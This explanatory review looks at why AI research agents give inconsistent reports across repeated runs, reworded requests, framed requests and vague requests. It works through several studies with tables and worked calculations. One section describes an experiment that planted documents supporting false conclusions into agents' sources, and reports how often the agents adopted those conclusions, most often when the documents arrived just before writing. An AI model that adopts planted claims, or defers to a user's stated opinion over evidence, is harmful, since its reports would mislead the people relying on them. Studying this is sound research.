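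The same request can give different reports because a provider processes many customers' inputs together in batches, and the calculations can come out slightly differently depending on the batch. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can reverse their order, and the texts diverge from then on. *Dating the Model* (2026) adds numerical precision and the type of graphics chip to the conditions that API users often can't control.

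The input may also change without the user's knowledge. A provider can insert its own instructions, called a system prompt, before the request, and these may include the current date. *Dating the Model* reports experiments in which the model returned identical outputs as long as this date stayed the same. So if the official sends the same request on Monday and Thursday, the model may receive two different texts.

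### Making repeated runs more alike

An agent's developers can reduce the variation in other ways. Zhai and colleagues tried three changes on a larger model, Qwen3-235B, with 20 difficult questions and ten runs for each.

They first made the agent write its summaries in a fixed format, then did the same for its updates. Each update had to list established facts, open questions, directions for the next search, and any contradictions or uncertainties. A fixed format leaves less room for differences in style that could influence the next step.

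The third change was to have the agent draft several independent sets of search queries early in a run and keep only the queries that appeared in every set. If no query did, the agent used the first set. The number of drafts fell to one as the run went on, because early differences had mattered most in the temperature experiment and extra drafts took time.

| Change | Accuracy | Answers | Findings | Citations | Average variance |
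|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Fixed format for summaries | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Fixed format for updates | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Both fixed formats | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Agreed search queries only | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With all three changes, the average variance fell from 0.69 to 0.47. This is a relative drop of 32%, though Zhai and colleagues report the 22-point difference as a 22% reduction. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.36, but that gain is less certain than it looks because, with 20 questions, it amounts to two or three going from always wrong to always right.

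Two runs of the improved agent still gave different answers 38% of the time, and a typical report lacked about three fifths of the findings in another. The agent was also wrong in almost two thirds of its runs, so two matching answers could both be wrong. Keeping only the search queries that its drafts agree on could even make an agent consistently miss something, if few drafts contain the useful query.

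People who buy access to a finished research agent can't make these changes themselves, so they have to allow for the product's run-to-run variation when they compare wordings.

### Why one study found steadier citations than the other

Zhai and colleagues found that citations varied less than findings. They conclude that agents retrieve fairly consistent sources and then interpret them differently. Pykälä and Kaski found almost no overlap in citations but more agreement on what the reports mentioned, which suggests that agents retrieve different sources and draw similar content from them.

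Converting Jaccard similarity to total variance puts the results on one scale. If two reports contain the same number of items and have a Jaccard similarity of $J$, they share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their items, and total variance is 1 minus that fraction. Pykälä and Kaski's similarity of 0.12 for entities therefore corresponds to a total variance of about 0.79, and their 0.01 for citations to about 0.98.

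| Experiment | Content | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Pykälä and Kaski, converted from medians | 0.79 (entities) | 0.98 |
| Zhai and colleagues, temperature experiment | 0.76 (findings) | 0.44 |
| Zhai and colleagues, larger model without changes | 0.83 (findings) | 0.62 |

The content figures are close together, so the disagreement is almost entirely about citations. Even the similarity in content is partly a coincidence, because reports can repeat an entity more easily than a finding. For example, two reports can both name Uganda but make entirely different claims about it.

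The tasks probably explain much of the gap in citations. One of Zhai and colleagues' questions is which year saw the largest percentage fall in the number of secondary school students "according to Director's Annual Reports", so any successful run has to find those reports. The cybersecurity request in the temperature experiment named no particular document. Thousands of pages could have supported a reasonable answer, and the agent cited only six or seven in each report it wrote.

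Zhai and colleagues chose a search service for its consistency, whereas Google's agent searched the live web. Zhai and colleagues' temperature experiment also allowed randomness in only one kind of decision at a time. Citation variance rose from 0.44 to 0.62 in the test with the larger model, where every decision could vary. The questions in that test were also harder, so the increase may have more than one cause.

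The HIV request resembles the cybersecurity request more than the question about school numbers, because many different pages could support a good report. The official should therefore expect two runs of the original wording to cite almost entirely different pages. If the original and the paraphrase also shared hardly any citations, the official couldn't tell from that whether the paraphrase had an effect, because citation overlap is already so close to zero that rewording can't lower it much further.

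### Early disturbances and late documents

In the temperature experiment, randomness had the most influence at the first step, but Zhu and colleagues found that misleading documents had the most influence when they arrived last.

Researchers wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, generated documents supporting it, and added them to the material available to the agents. They tested two open frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each, all at a temperature of 0. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion as its own. No report did so without the planted documents. The share was 40.5% when the documents were added before the research began, 44.2% when they were added during the research, and 85.5% when they were added just before the agent wrote its report.

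Zhu and colleagues suggest that when a document enters early, the rest of the research may contradict or displace it. The comparison between the frameworks supports this. WebThinker breaks a task into finer sub-questions and condenses what it reads into notes, so an early document passes through more stages before the writing begins. When the documents entered at the start, WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 28% of reports and DeerFlow in 53%. When they entered just before writing, WebThinker lost this advantage, adopting the false conclusion in 88% of reports compared with DeerFlow's 83%.

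The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes. One measured total variance, which rises with any difference between reports, while Zhu and colleagues looked for one particular conclusion. Suppose an agent working on the HIV request opens a page about medicine pick-up points in its first search. It may then read mostly South African studies and write a report that differs in nearly everything except its conclusion, even if it never cites that first page. A persuasive document that the agent reads just before writing could reverse the conclusion while leaving most of the other findings unchanged.

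Zhai and colleagues also raised the temperature only during the first three research steps, so they didn't test a higher temperature while the agent wrote the report, which is when Zhu and colleagues saw the largest effect.

If an agent keeps the user's request in its context, the wording could affect it at both points. The two experiments make this plausible, but neither varied the request, so they don't show how much the wording matters at either point.

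### A changed request affects every step

Raising the temperature only imperfectly imitates changing the request. It adds randomness to selected steps, and its effect differs from run to run. One run may drift towards couriers and another towards pick-up points, but these differences tend to cancel out over many runs. In Zhai and colleagues' formulas, by contrast, the request $q$ appears in all three decisions at every step. A new wording therefore affects each search query, summary and update in every run, and pushes them in the same direction each time.

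Total variance measures how widely the reports for one wording spread around their own average. The wording effect is the distance between the averages for two wordings. The definition of variance links the two:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}E\|X-Y\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{TV}(X)+\text{TV}(Y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_X-\mu_Y\|^2$$

$X$ and $Y$ are reports for the first and second wordings, written as scaled rows, and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average rows for each wording. The left side is the average disagreement between reports for different wordings. The first term on the right is run-to-run variation, and the second is the wording effect. Suppose the original and the framed HIV request both have a total variance of 0.80, and an original and a framed report disagree by 0.85 on average. The wording effect is then 0.05, and the other 0.80 is run-to-run variation that would occur even if the wording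 stayed the same.

An important change can produce only a small number on this scale. Suppose each report contains 100 findings, and the finding that home delivery succeeded appears in half of the original reports and all of the framed ones. This finding contributes only about 0.001 to the wording effect. Now suppose the official compares only the overall conclusions, which are either "success" or "mixed". Total variance is 0.5 for the original request and 0 for the framed one, and an original and a framed report disagree half of the time. The wording effect on the conclusion is therefore 0.25, half of all the disagreement between the two wordings.

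## Rewording or reframing the same question

A limited search found no published experiment that tests paraphrases directly by giving a research agent several wordings of one request, running each wording several times and comparing the whole reports. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) notes that research tools from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI return markedly different reports even for identical prompts, so such an experiment would need many runs.

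The closest evidence comes from experiments on agents that also plan, use tools and work through many steps, but whose tasks end in something a program can check, such as a short answer or a changed booking. These experiments show whether rewording can disrupt a long chain of steps, but not how much it would change a report.

### Fifteen agents on reworded tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA each have one short correct answer, and may require the agent to browse the web, run code and read files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if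 the database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The paraphrases imitate people typing in a hurry, with abbreviations, typos, missing words and asides, but GPT-4o had to keep all the original information. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also kept writing in this style for the rest of the conversation.

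The team then calculated a prompt robustness ratio for each agent:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

The ratio is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases, $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$, divided by its accuracy on the original wording, $\text{Acc}_0$. An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 48% of the reworded ones has a ratio of 0.80. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent can't score higher by doing better on the paraphrases than on the original wording.

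Averaged over both benchmarks, the ratios ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. On GAIA alone, they ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The mean on GAIA was also 0.82, and the combined figures imply a mean of about 0.90 on τ-bench.

The table shows the five most accurate agents on GAIA. Multiplying the accuracy by the ratio gives the approximate accuracy on the paraphrases.

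| Accuracy, original wording | Prompt robustness ratio | Accuracy, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.88 | 70% |
| 76.2% | 0.86 | 66% |
| 73.3% | 0.96 | 70% |
| 68.5% | 0.77 | 53% |
| 62.8% | 0.91 | 57% |

Rewording changed the agents' ranking, as it did for single answers. The best agent's 6-point lead over the third disappeared. The agent in the last row, which runs on GPT-5.5, overtook one that had been almost 6 points ahead of it on the original wording. Princeton's *Agent* profile of GPT-5.5 lists the same accuracy figure, which confirms that the agent runs on that model.

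The five more accurate agents were somewhat less sensitive to rewording, with an average ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the other ten. But this pattern was inconsistent. The agent with 68.5% accuracy lost a larger share of its correct answers than two agents that were less than half as accurate.

Run-to-run variation explains little of the larger drops. The team ran each original task five times and scored the agent's consistency on it as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent that fell from 68.5% to about 53% had an average consistency of 0.84 on GAIA. By a rough calculation, that much chance variation would move its average accuracy over all questions and runs by only about one point, so the rewording caused nearly all of its 16-point drop.

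### Why rewording may have cost more on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference between the benchmarks comes from how much freedom the agent has. In τ-bench, a reworded instruction, such as a request to cancel a flight, still leads to one of a few valid sequences of actions, and the simulated customer may correct a misunderstanding. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may choose a different search strategy, and each later step builds on that choice.

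If they are right, research agents should be at least as sensitive as the agents on GAIA, because they search the same open web and usually for longer. The official's HIV request also has no single answer that would expose a mistake. However, a GAIA question can depend on one fact on one page, while many pages could support the same conclusion about whether patients stayed on treatment, so an agent that searches differently may still reach that conclusion.

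The team didn't test this explanation, and at least two others fit the same results. One is the difference in scoring between the benchmarks. GAIA requires an exact match with the reference answer, with some allowance for formatting, whereas τ-bench checks the database and ignores how the agent phrases its replies. If a casual paraphrase leads the agent to answer casually or obscures a formatting instruction, GAIA's scorer may reject a correct answer. Rigid scoring had exaggerated prompt sensitivity in single answers, and it could do the same here. Rescoring the GAIA answers with a more tolerant judge would show how much of the drop remains.

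The original wording may also have had an unfair advantage. GAIA's questions are public, and the team found many cases in which agents looked up the answers in an online copy of the benchmark. The team blocked common copies before producing its final results, but a model may also have seen the questions in training, which could make them easier in their original wording than in any paraphrase. The official's HIV request has no such familiar version, so rewording it would not cause this part of the drop.

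The paraphrases also combine rewording with poor typing. In the experiments on internal representations, typing errors shifted the representations most and synonyms shifted them least, so a carefully written paraphrase may have less effect than the ones tested. Rabanser and colleagues defined three other levels of rewording, from mild changes of synonyms and formality to complete conversational rewrites, but their main results use only the hurried style.

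The team calls it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with rewording. On GAIA, the median ratio was 1.00 with random tool failures and 0.82 with paraphrases. This difference is less striking than it looks, because few of the failures reached the agent. The simulation affected 20% of tool calls, but according to the team's pseudocode, it then retried each one up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the agent. In the paraphrase test, every task had a changed instruction from start to finish.

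### What the ratio hides

As with the average scores for single answers, gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording. If paraphrasing makes 15 of these answers wrong and corrects 15 others, the agent still answers 60 correctly and the ratio is 1.00, although rewording changed the outcome for 30 questions.

The cap hides improvements in the same way. If the paraphrases had fixed 25 answers and spoiled 15, the accuracy would be 70% and the uncapped ratio 1.17, but the reported ratio would still be 1.00. The cap also biases the average slightly downwards. If rewording had no effect, chance would put some agents' ratios a little above 1 and others a little below. The cap would reduce the higher ratios to 1 and leave the lower ones unchanged, so the average would be below 1.

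A high ratio can mean little when an agent solves few tasks, because it has few successes to lose. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, had a perfect ratio of 1.000 on τ-bench but solved only 20.5% of the tasks, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. That is about five of the 26 tasks. Judging by the accuracy figures, it also had the lowest ratio on GAIA, 0.66, where it answered only 12.9% of the original questions correctly.

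The ratio also averages over the paraphrases. If the agent succeeds with four wordings of a question and always fails with the fifth, it still keeps 80% of its accuracy. The studies of single answers often reported the gap between the best and worst wording. That gap is larger by construction, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

The ratio's greatest limitation for research agents is that it depends only on whether the final answer is right, so two runs could consult entirely different pages and count as identical. Suppose a program scored the HIV reports only on whether they concluded that patients stayed on treatment. The original and the paraphrase might have a ratio of 1.00 even if one report covered four programmes in Uganda and the other covered three in South Africa.

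### A smaller test with several changes at once

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. When the instructions were heavily altered, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% with Gemini and from 95.0% to 88.8% with GPT-4o.

Gupta interprets the drop as brittleness to paraphrasing, but the altered instructions also contained irrelevant information and mid-task corrections. For example, a customer might ask for a flight on Tuesday, mention a cousin's wedding and then change the day to Wednesday. An agent that books Tuesday has failed to follow the customer's correction, which is a different problem from sensitivity to wording.

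The sample is also small. Each of the two percentages for Gemini comes from 160 attempts, so the drop corresponds to 14 additional failures. The attempts cover only 20 tasks, each tried eight times across two kinds of agent, with or without simulated tool failures, so two difficult rewordings could account for all 14.

Gupta's definition of a correct result is the more useful contribution for research agents. Two instructions with the same meaning should lead to the same final state, such as a confirmed booking for the right passenger, even if the agent takes different steps. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

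Even without a perfect report on home delivery of HIV medicines to compare with the agent's, the official can expect the report's conclusion to stay the same if "stay on treatment" in the request becomes "remain on treatment". The official can also expect the programmes it covers to change if "sub-Saharan Africa" becomes "South-East Asia". Deciding what has to stay the same is harder for a report than for a booking, which has a few fields that must match, because two good reports can differ in most of their findings.

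### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

All these tests assume that the paraphrases ask for the same thing. An example from Rabanser and colleagues shows how easily this assumption can fail. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

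The paraphrase has the same correct answer, but the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Paraphrases like this could make an agent look more robust than it is, because the easier question offsets any confusion the casual style causes.

Another rewording makes the task harder. In the original, a customer wants to fly from New York to Seattle with three checked bags. In the rewording, the customer says "I'll have a few bags with me", three in total, and doesn't mention that they are checked. An agent could reasonably assume they are cabin bags, but would then leave the database in the wrong state. The rewording also turns a preference for leaving after 11 AM into a refusal to leave any earlier. The main results don't use conversational rewrites like this one, but the same model wrote the paraphrases they do use. The only filtering the team describes removed formatting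 leftovers and rewordings shorter than ten characters.

A hurried version of the HIV request could have the same problem:

> "need a report on hiv meds delivered to ppls homes in africa during covid, which programs did it + did patients stay on treatment"

Egypt and Morocco are in "Africa" but not in "sub-Saharan Africa", although most readers would take the two wordings for the same request. If the prompt says "Africa" and the report includes a programme in Morocco, the agent has followed the request correctly.

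One way to check whether two wordings are paraphrases is to look for a report that would satisfy one but not the other. A report with a chapter on Morocco satisfies the hurried version but not the original, so those two are not paraphrases. Such a report is hard to think of for "stay on treatment" and "remain on treatment". This check is stricter than asking whether two sentences sound alike, and it doesn't depend on how the agent responds to them.

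Changes in emphasis are harder to judge. *When Stability Fails* reports that two nearly identical prompts led to different lists of the top 20 genes. Each prompt gave a stable list over repeated runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper acknowledges that the emphasis also shifted between the prompts. The model may have been oversensitive to a small change in wording, or it may have correctly followed a small change in what the prompt asked for. Repeating the runs can't settle this, because the lists would be stable in either case.

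The example also shows that consistency over repeated runs does not measure sensitivity to wording. A scientist who ran one of the prompts ten times would see the same genes each time and might conclude that the selection was reliable, so it would be safer to try another wording as well.

### When a changed conclusion is reasonable

Unlike rewording, framing adds something new to the request. The official's framed request adds that home delivery "was clearly a success". If the agent reaches a more favourable conclusion, it may have deferred to the official's opinion, or it may have treated that opinion as evidence, since people who know a subject tend to have better opinions about it.

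Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much an opinion should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{opinion})}{P(\text{no success} \mid \text{opinion})} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{no success})} \times \frac{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{opinion} \mid \text{no success})}$$

The last fraction is the probability that an official would call home delivery a success if it was one, divided by the probability that they would do so if it wasn't. Suppose these are 80% and 60%, because officials tend to speak well of such programmes either way. If the agent started with even odds, the official's opinion should raise the probability of success only to 57%. A few well-conducted studies of whether patients stayed on treatment should easily outweigh it.

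Even this small shift may be too much, because the official may have formed the opinion by reading the same studies the agent is about to find. Counting both would then count the same evidence twice. Once the agent has read the studies, the opinion should make almost no difference.

The official might instead write, "Our own clinic records show that 91% of home delivery patients were still on treatment after a year." This gives the agent evidence it couldn't find on the web. A more favourable conclusion can be reasonable, provided that the report gives the source of the figure and says that nobody outside the ministry has checked it.

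The answer also depends on what the official wants to know. If the official asks what the published studies found, the ministry's records should not change that part of the report, but if the official asks whether home delivery works, the agent should include the records in its answer. In either case, an agent that reports different retention figures for the same published study has made an error.

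The table applies this to four sentences that the official might add to the original HIV request.

| Added sentence | What may change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Home delivery was clearly a success." | The report may discuss whether the evidence supports this claim | The programmes covered, their retention figures and the conclusion |
| "I am mainly interested in the cost." | More space and more sources on cost | The conclusion about whether patients stayed on treatment |
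| "Our own records show that 91% stayed on treatment." | The overall conclusion, with the figure attributed to the ministry | The figures from published studies |
| "I want to know which programmes lost patients." | The report may concentrate on programmes with poor retention | The retention figure for each programme |

The last sentence assumes that some programmes lost patients. If the agent finds none that lost an unusual number, it should say so instead of presenting an ordinary programme as a failure. It should also say that it chose the programmes for their poor results. Otherwise the official might read an accurate report on the three worst programmes and conclude that home delivery failed everywhere.

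Some tasks come with explicit rules about what a user's wording may change. In τ-bench, the airline's policy determines who gets a refund, so a customer's message may change the outcome only if it contains a fact that matters under the policy. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a safety violation if an agent makes an unauthorised exception because a customer appeals to its emotions, falsely claims authority or threatens to complain. A research agent has no such rules, so it has to judge whether a sentence in the request is evidence, a preference or just an opinion.

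The final report may not reveal how the agent treated the framing. Suppose the original and framed requests both lead the agent to conclude that home delivery worked. In the original run, it searched for "HIV home delivery retention" and found mostly positive results. In the framed run, it searched only for "HIV home delivery success". The framed report's conclusion rests on weaker grounds, because the agent would probably have missed any evidence against it. The official would have to compare the two runs' search queries to notice this.

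## Leaving out or blurring a detail

When the official forgets to write "in sub-Saharan Africa", the agent receives a different question. A report on home delivery worldwide answers that question correctly, but it isn't the report the official wanted. To measure this loss, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave three agents several hundred complete requests and vaguer versions of each, then checked how well the reports served the original purpose.

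### What people add when they ask again

To find out which details people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected requests from three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks, the researchers put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, the open research agent that Shao and colleagues built. If a report fell short of what they expected, they revised and resubmitted the request until they were satisfied. Because the agent couldn't continue a conversation, every revision was a complete new request.

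This produced 203 pairs of first and final requests. In 176 of them, the final request contained information missing from the first. Two members of the team read the pairs independently, labelled what the researchers had added, and agreed on three kinds of missing information.

| Missing information | Share of the 176 pairs | What it covers | Example from the later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | Time, place, population or field | "during the COVID-19 pandemic", in a question about home delivery of HIV medicines |
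| Terminology | 37% | Precise technical terms and names | "non-aspirin NSAIDs" becomes "pain relievers" |
| Preferences | 33% | Criteria, comparisons or format | A wish for a detailed comparison of strengths and weaknesses |

Together, the three kinds cover 94% of the pairs, and 21% of the pairs lacked more than one kind of detail. The region the official left out is a detail about scope.

The percentages come from only three people, who shared their conversations only when the first report had disappointed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often people leave something out. Some of the users may also have learned the missing information from the first report, and so could not have included it in their original request. For example, a person who writes "pain relievers" may not know the term "NSAID" until the agent uses it.

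### Turning complete requests into vague ones

For the main experiment, the team took 500 requests from the ResearchQA benchmark, a further set from ScholarQA-Bench, and all 100 from DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5.4 mini checked which kinds of detail each request contained and, for each kind, wrote a version of the request without it. It deleted scope and preferences, and replaced technical terms with general words. It also wrote a version with all the details removed. Two team members then checked the 1,922 altered requests by hand. They revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% because of how the model had blurred the technical terms.

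They also tested whether the altered requests resembled real ones. GPT-5.4 mini made vague versions of the junior researchers' final requests, and GPT-4o tried to tell each one from the researcher's actual first request. It was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, when guessing would give 50%. With 486 pairs, luck alone would rarely produce 58%, so the imitations were good but not perfect. The test is also weak evidence of whether a real user would omit the particular detail that the model removed from a benchmark question.

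### How far the scores fell

The three agents were DR Tulu, which runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters, Tongyi DeepResearch, which runs on one with 30 billion, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Each could make at most 15 tool calls per request. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the reports, and it scored all of them against the complete request, even when the agent had received a vague one:

$$\Delta = E_q\big[S(a(q_r);\, q) - S(a(q);\, q)\big]$$

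Here $q$ is the complete request, $q_r$ is the version without a detail, and $a(\cdot)$ is the agent's report. The score $S$ measures how well each report satisfies $q$, even when the agent was given $q_r$. The difference in scores is averaged over all requests that contained the detail. The paper's counts suggest that each agent ran once per version, so the difference between any single pair of reports also includes run-to-run variation, most of which cancels out over hundreds of pairs.

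The table shows average scores. "n.s." means the change from the complete request was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Vaguer terms | All details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.694 (n.s.) | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
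| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.504 (n.s.) | 0.431 (n.s.) | 0.438 | 0.308 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.495 (n.s.) | 0.489 (n.s.) | 0.496 (n.s.) | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.414 (n.s.) | 0.357 | 0.395 (n.s.) | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.441 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.387 (n.s.) | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.214 |
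| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.350 | 0.259 |

Removing all the details lowered every agent's score on every benchmark. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu's rubric coverage fell from 0.791 to 0.294. Removing only the scope and blurring only the terms each caused a significant drop in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. Removing only the preferences did so in four. The effects were much weaker on ScholarQA-Bench, where seven of the nine changes to a single kind of detail had no significant effect.

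The columns cover different requests, so subtracting one from another can be misleading. DR Tulu's average on ScholarQA-Bench goes from 0.477 to 0.504 when preferences are missing, but the second figure covers only the 65 requests that stated a preference, and those may have been easier. The significance tests avoid this problem by comparing each altered request with its own original. The last column can also be safely compared with the first on ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, where it covers all the requests but one.

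The evidence that preferences matter less is weaker than the evidence on scope and terms. Only 27 ResearchQA requests stated a preference. Omitting one would also hardly affect the score, because the benchmark's rubrics check for particular facts, explanations and cited papers. If the official asked for a table and got four pages of prose, the report would lose no points under such a rubric.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares each report with a reference report that Google's research agent wrote in 2025. The score is the report's points divided by the sum of its points and the reference's, so 0.5 means that the two are equally good. DR Tulu's fall from 0.457 to 0.258 therefore means that its reports went from about 84% of the reference's points to about 35%. These scores can't be compared with the rubric coverage on ResearchQA, which uses a different scale.

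### Why the largest drop needs care

The requests with all details removed seem to be vaguer than Wen and colleagues describe. They say these versions combine all the other changes that apply to a request. For ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 mini produced 539 versions with one kind of detail altered (274 for scope, 238 for terms and 27 for preferences) and 499 with everything removed. If each of the 499 original requests contained at least one kind of detail, at most 40 contained two or more. For nearly all of them, removing everything should then have been the same as removing one kind of detail, but the versions with everything removed scored far lower.

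The instructions to GPT-5.4 mini probably explain this. For the last version, it had to "Remove all the important details in the user query", and the three kinds of detail appeared only as examples. The fall to 0.294 therefore shows the effect of removing nearly everything specific. The columns for scope and terms are more relevant to a user who forgets one detail.

The experiment also had no control in which GPT-5.4 mini reworded a request but kept every detail, so rewording alone could have caused part of each drop. That part is probably small, because when GPT-5.4 mini rewrote DeepResearch Bench requests to remove preferences, the averages were within 0.02 of those for complete requests.

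### Four pairs of reports

The individual cases show better than the averages when a missing detail matters. All four come from ResearchQA and DR Tulu.

One request asked about the benefits and risks of treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with tranexamic acid. This drug helps blood clot, and patients can inhale it as a mist. Given the complete request, the agent wrote about bleeding after tonsil surgery, including the care of children and when to return to surgery if the bleeding continued, and the report scored 0.833. When the request didn't mention tonsil surgery, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, with some material on nosebleeds and sinus operations, and the report scored 0.417. The second report still covered bleeding control and safety, but much of it would be irrelevant to a surgeon treating a patient who is bleeding after tonsil surgery.

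In another request, the agent had to explain how the drug methotrexate works against moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" didn't affect the score, which was 1.0 for both reports. The agent still discussed severe cases, presumably because most studies of methotrexate for eczema involve such patients.

Blurring a term had equally uneven effects. *Duddingtonia flagrans* is a fungus that catches tiny worms in nets. With its name in the request, the agent's report on how temperature affects these nets scored 0.75. When "a fungus" replaced the name, the agent covered other worm-trapping species as well as structures in mushrooms, and the score fell to 0.25.

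The last request was about how sodium hydroxide treatment helps zeolite, a porous mineral, clean biogas. GPT-5.4 mini replaced the names of the two substances with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", and the score rose from 0.594 to 0.844. The agent still wrote about sodium hydroxide and zeolites, but it also considered other bases and minerals, the effect of humidity, and how well gas reaches the pores. The benchmark gives each rubric item 0 to 4 points, so the score rose from 19 to 27 points out of 32, which is equivalent to two items going from absent to fully covered. Each version was run only once, so chance could explain some or all of the improvement.

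Leaving out a detail has little effect on the report if the remaining words lead the agent to the same literature. The region missing from the official's prompt would hardly matter if most published studies of home delivery came from sub-Saharan Africa, but it would matter a great deal if the search results were mostly about American pharmacies.

### An intent the agent was never told

The report on coughing up blood lost half its points for answering the question the agent had received, because the score measures how well the agent recovers an intention that the request no longer states. Users care about that, but a low score doesn't mean the agent did anything wrong. A human expert given a request that said only "a fungus" could not have known which one the user meant either. Wen and colleagues had no human researchers answer the vague requests, so nobody knows how much of the loss a better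 agent could avoid without asking the user to clarify.

The loss is especially visible in *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to derive the questions and most of the rubric items from the same sections of published survey articles. It kept only questions that made sense on their own and that different experts would answer in similar ways. Each question has about seven or eight rubric items that fit its exact scope. If a question loses the words "after tonsil surgery", the report is still graded on tonsil surgery. The official's HIV request allows many different good reports, so one missing phrase may do less harm there than on this benchmark.

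Citation quality changed much less than coverage. Wen's team measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 on two of the benchmarks. With all details removed, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant.

Wen and colleagues conclude that vague requests don't cause more hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported claims. However, they checked only claims with citations, and a non-significant change doesn't rule out a small effect. Their result still means that a user can't rely on citations to reveal that the agent misunderstood the request. If the agent guesses the wrong region, the official may check every link and find that the sources support the report.

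### Do better agents lose more?

Wen and colleagues also claim that agents with stronger research ability are more sensitive to missing details. They base this on how many points each agent lost when all details were removed. For each benchmark, the table lists the agents from highest to lowest score on complete requests and adds the loss as a share of that score.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete request | Points lost | Share lost |
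|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.506 | 60% |
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.497 | 63% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.395 | 65% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.147 | 28% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.169 | 35% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.231 | 53% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.199 | 44% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.172 | 40% |
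| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.177 | 45% |

(The paper gives 25.8% for GPT-5.4 on ScholarQA-Bench, but its own averages imply 28%.)

The claim fits the points lost on ResearchQA. On ScholarQA-Bench the order is reversed, and the best agent loses the fewest points. The weakest agent loses the largest share of its original score on all three benchmarks. An agent that scores 0.84 also has more points to lose than one that scores 0.61, so it would lose more points even if a vague request reduced every agent to the same low score.

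Relative losses don't settle the question either, because they depend on the scale. If DeepResearch Bench scores are converted to a share of the reference report's points, the losses are about 59% for DR Tulu, 58% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for Tongyi, so the best agent again loses the most.

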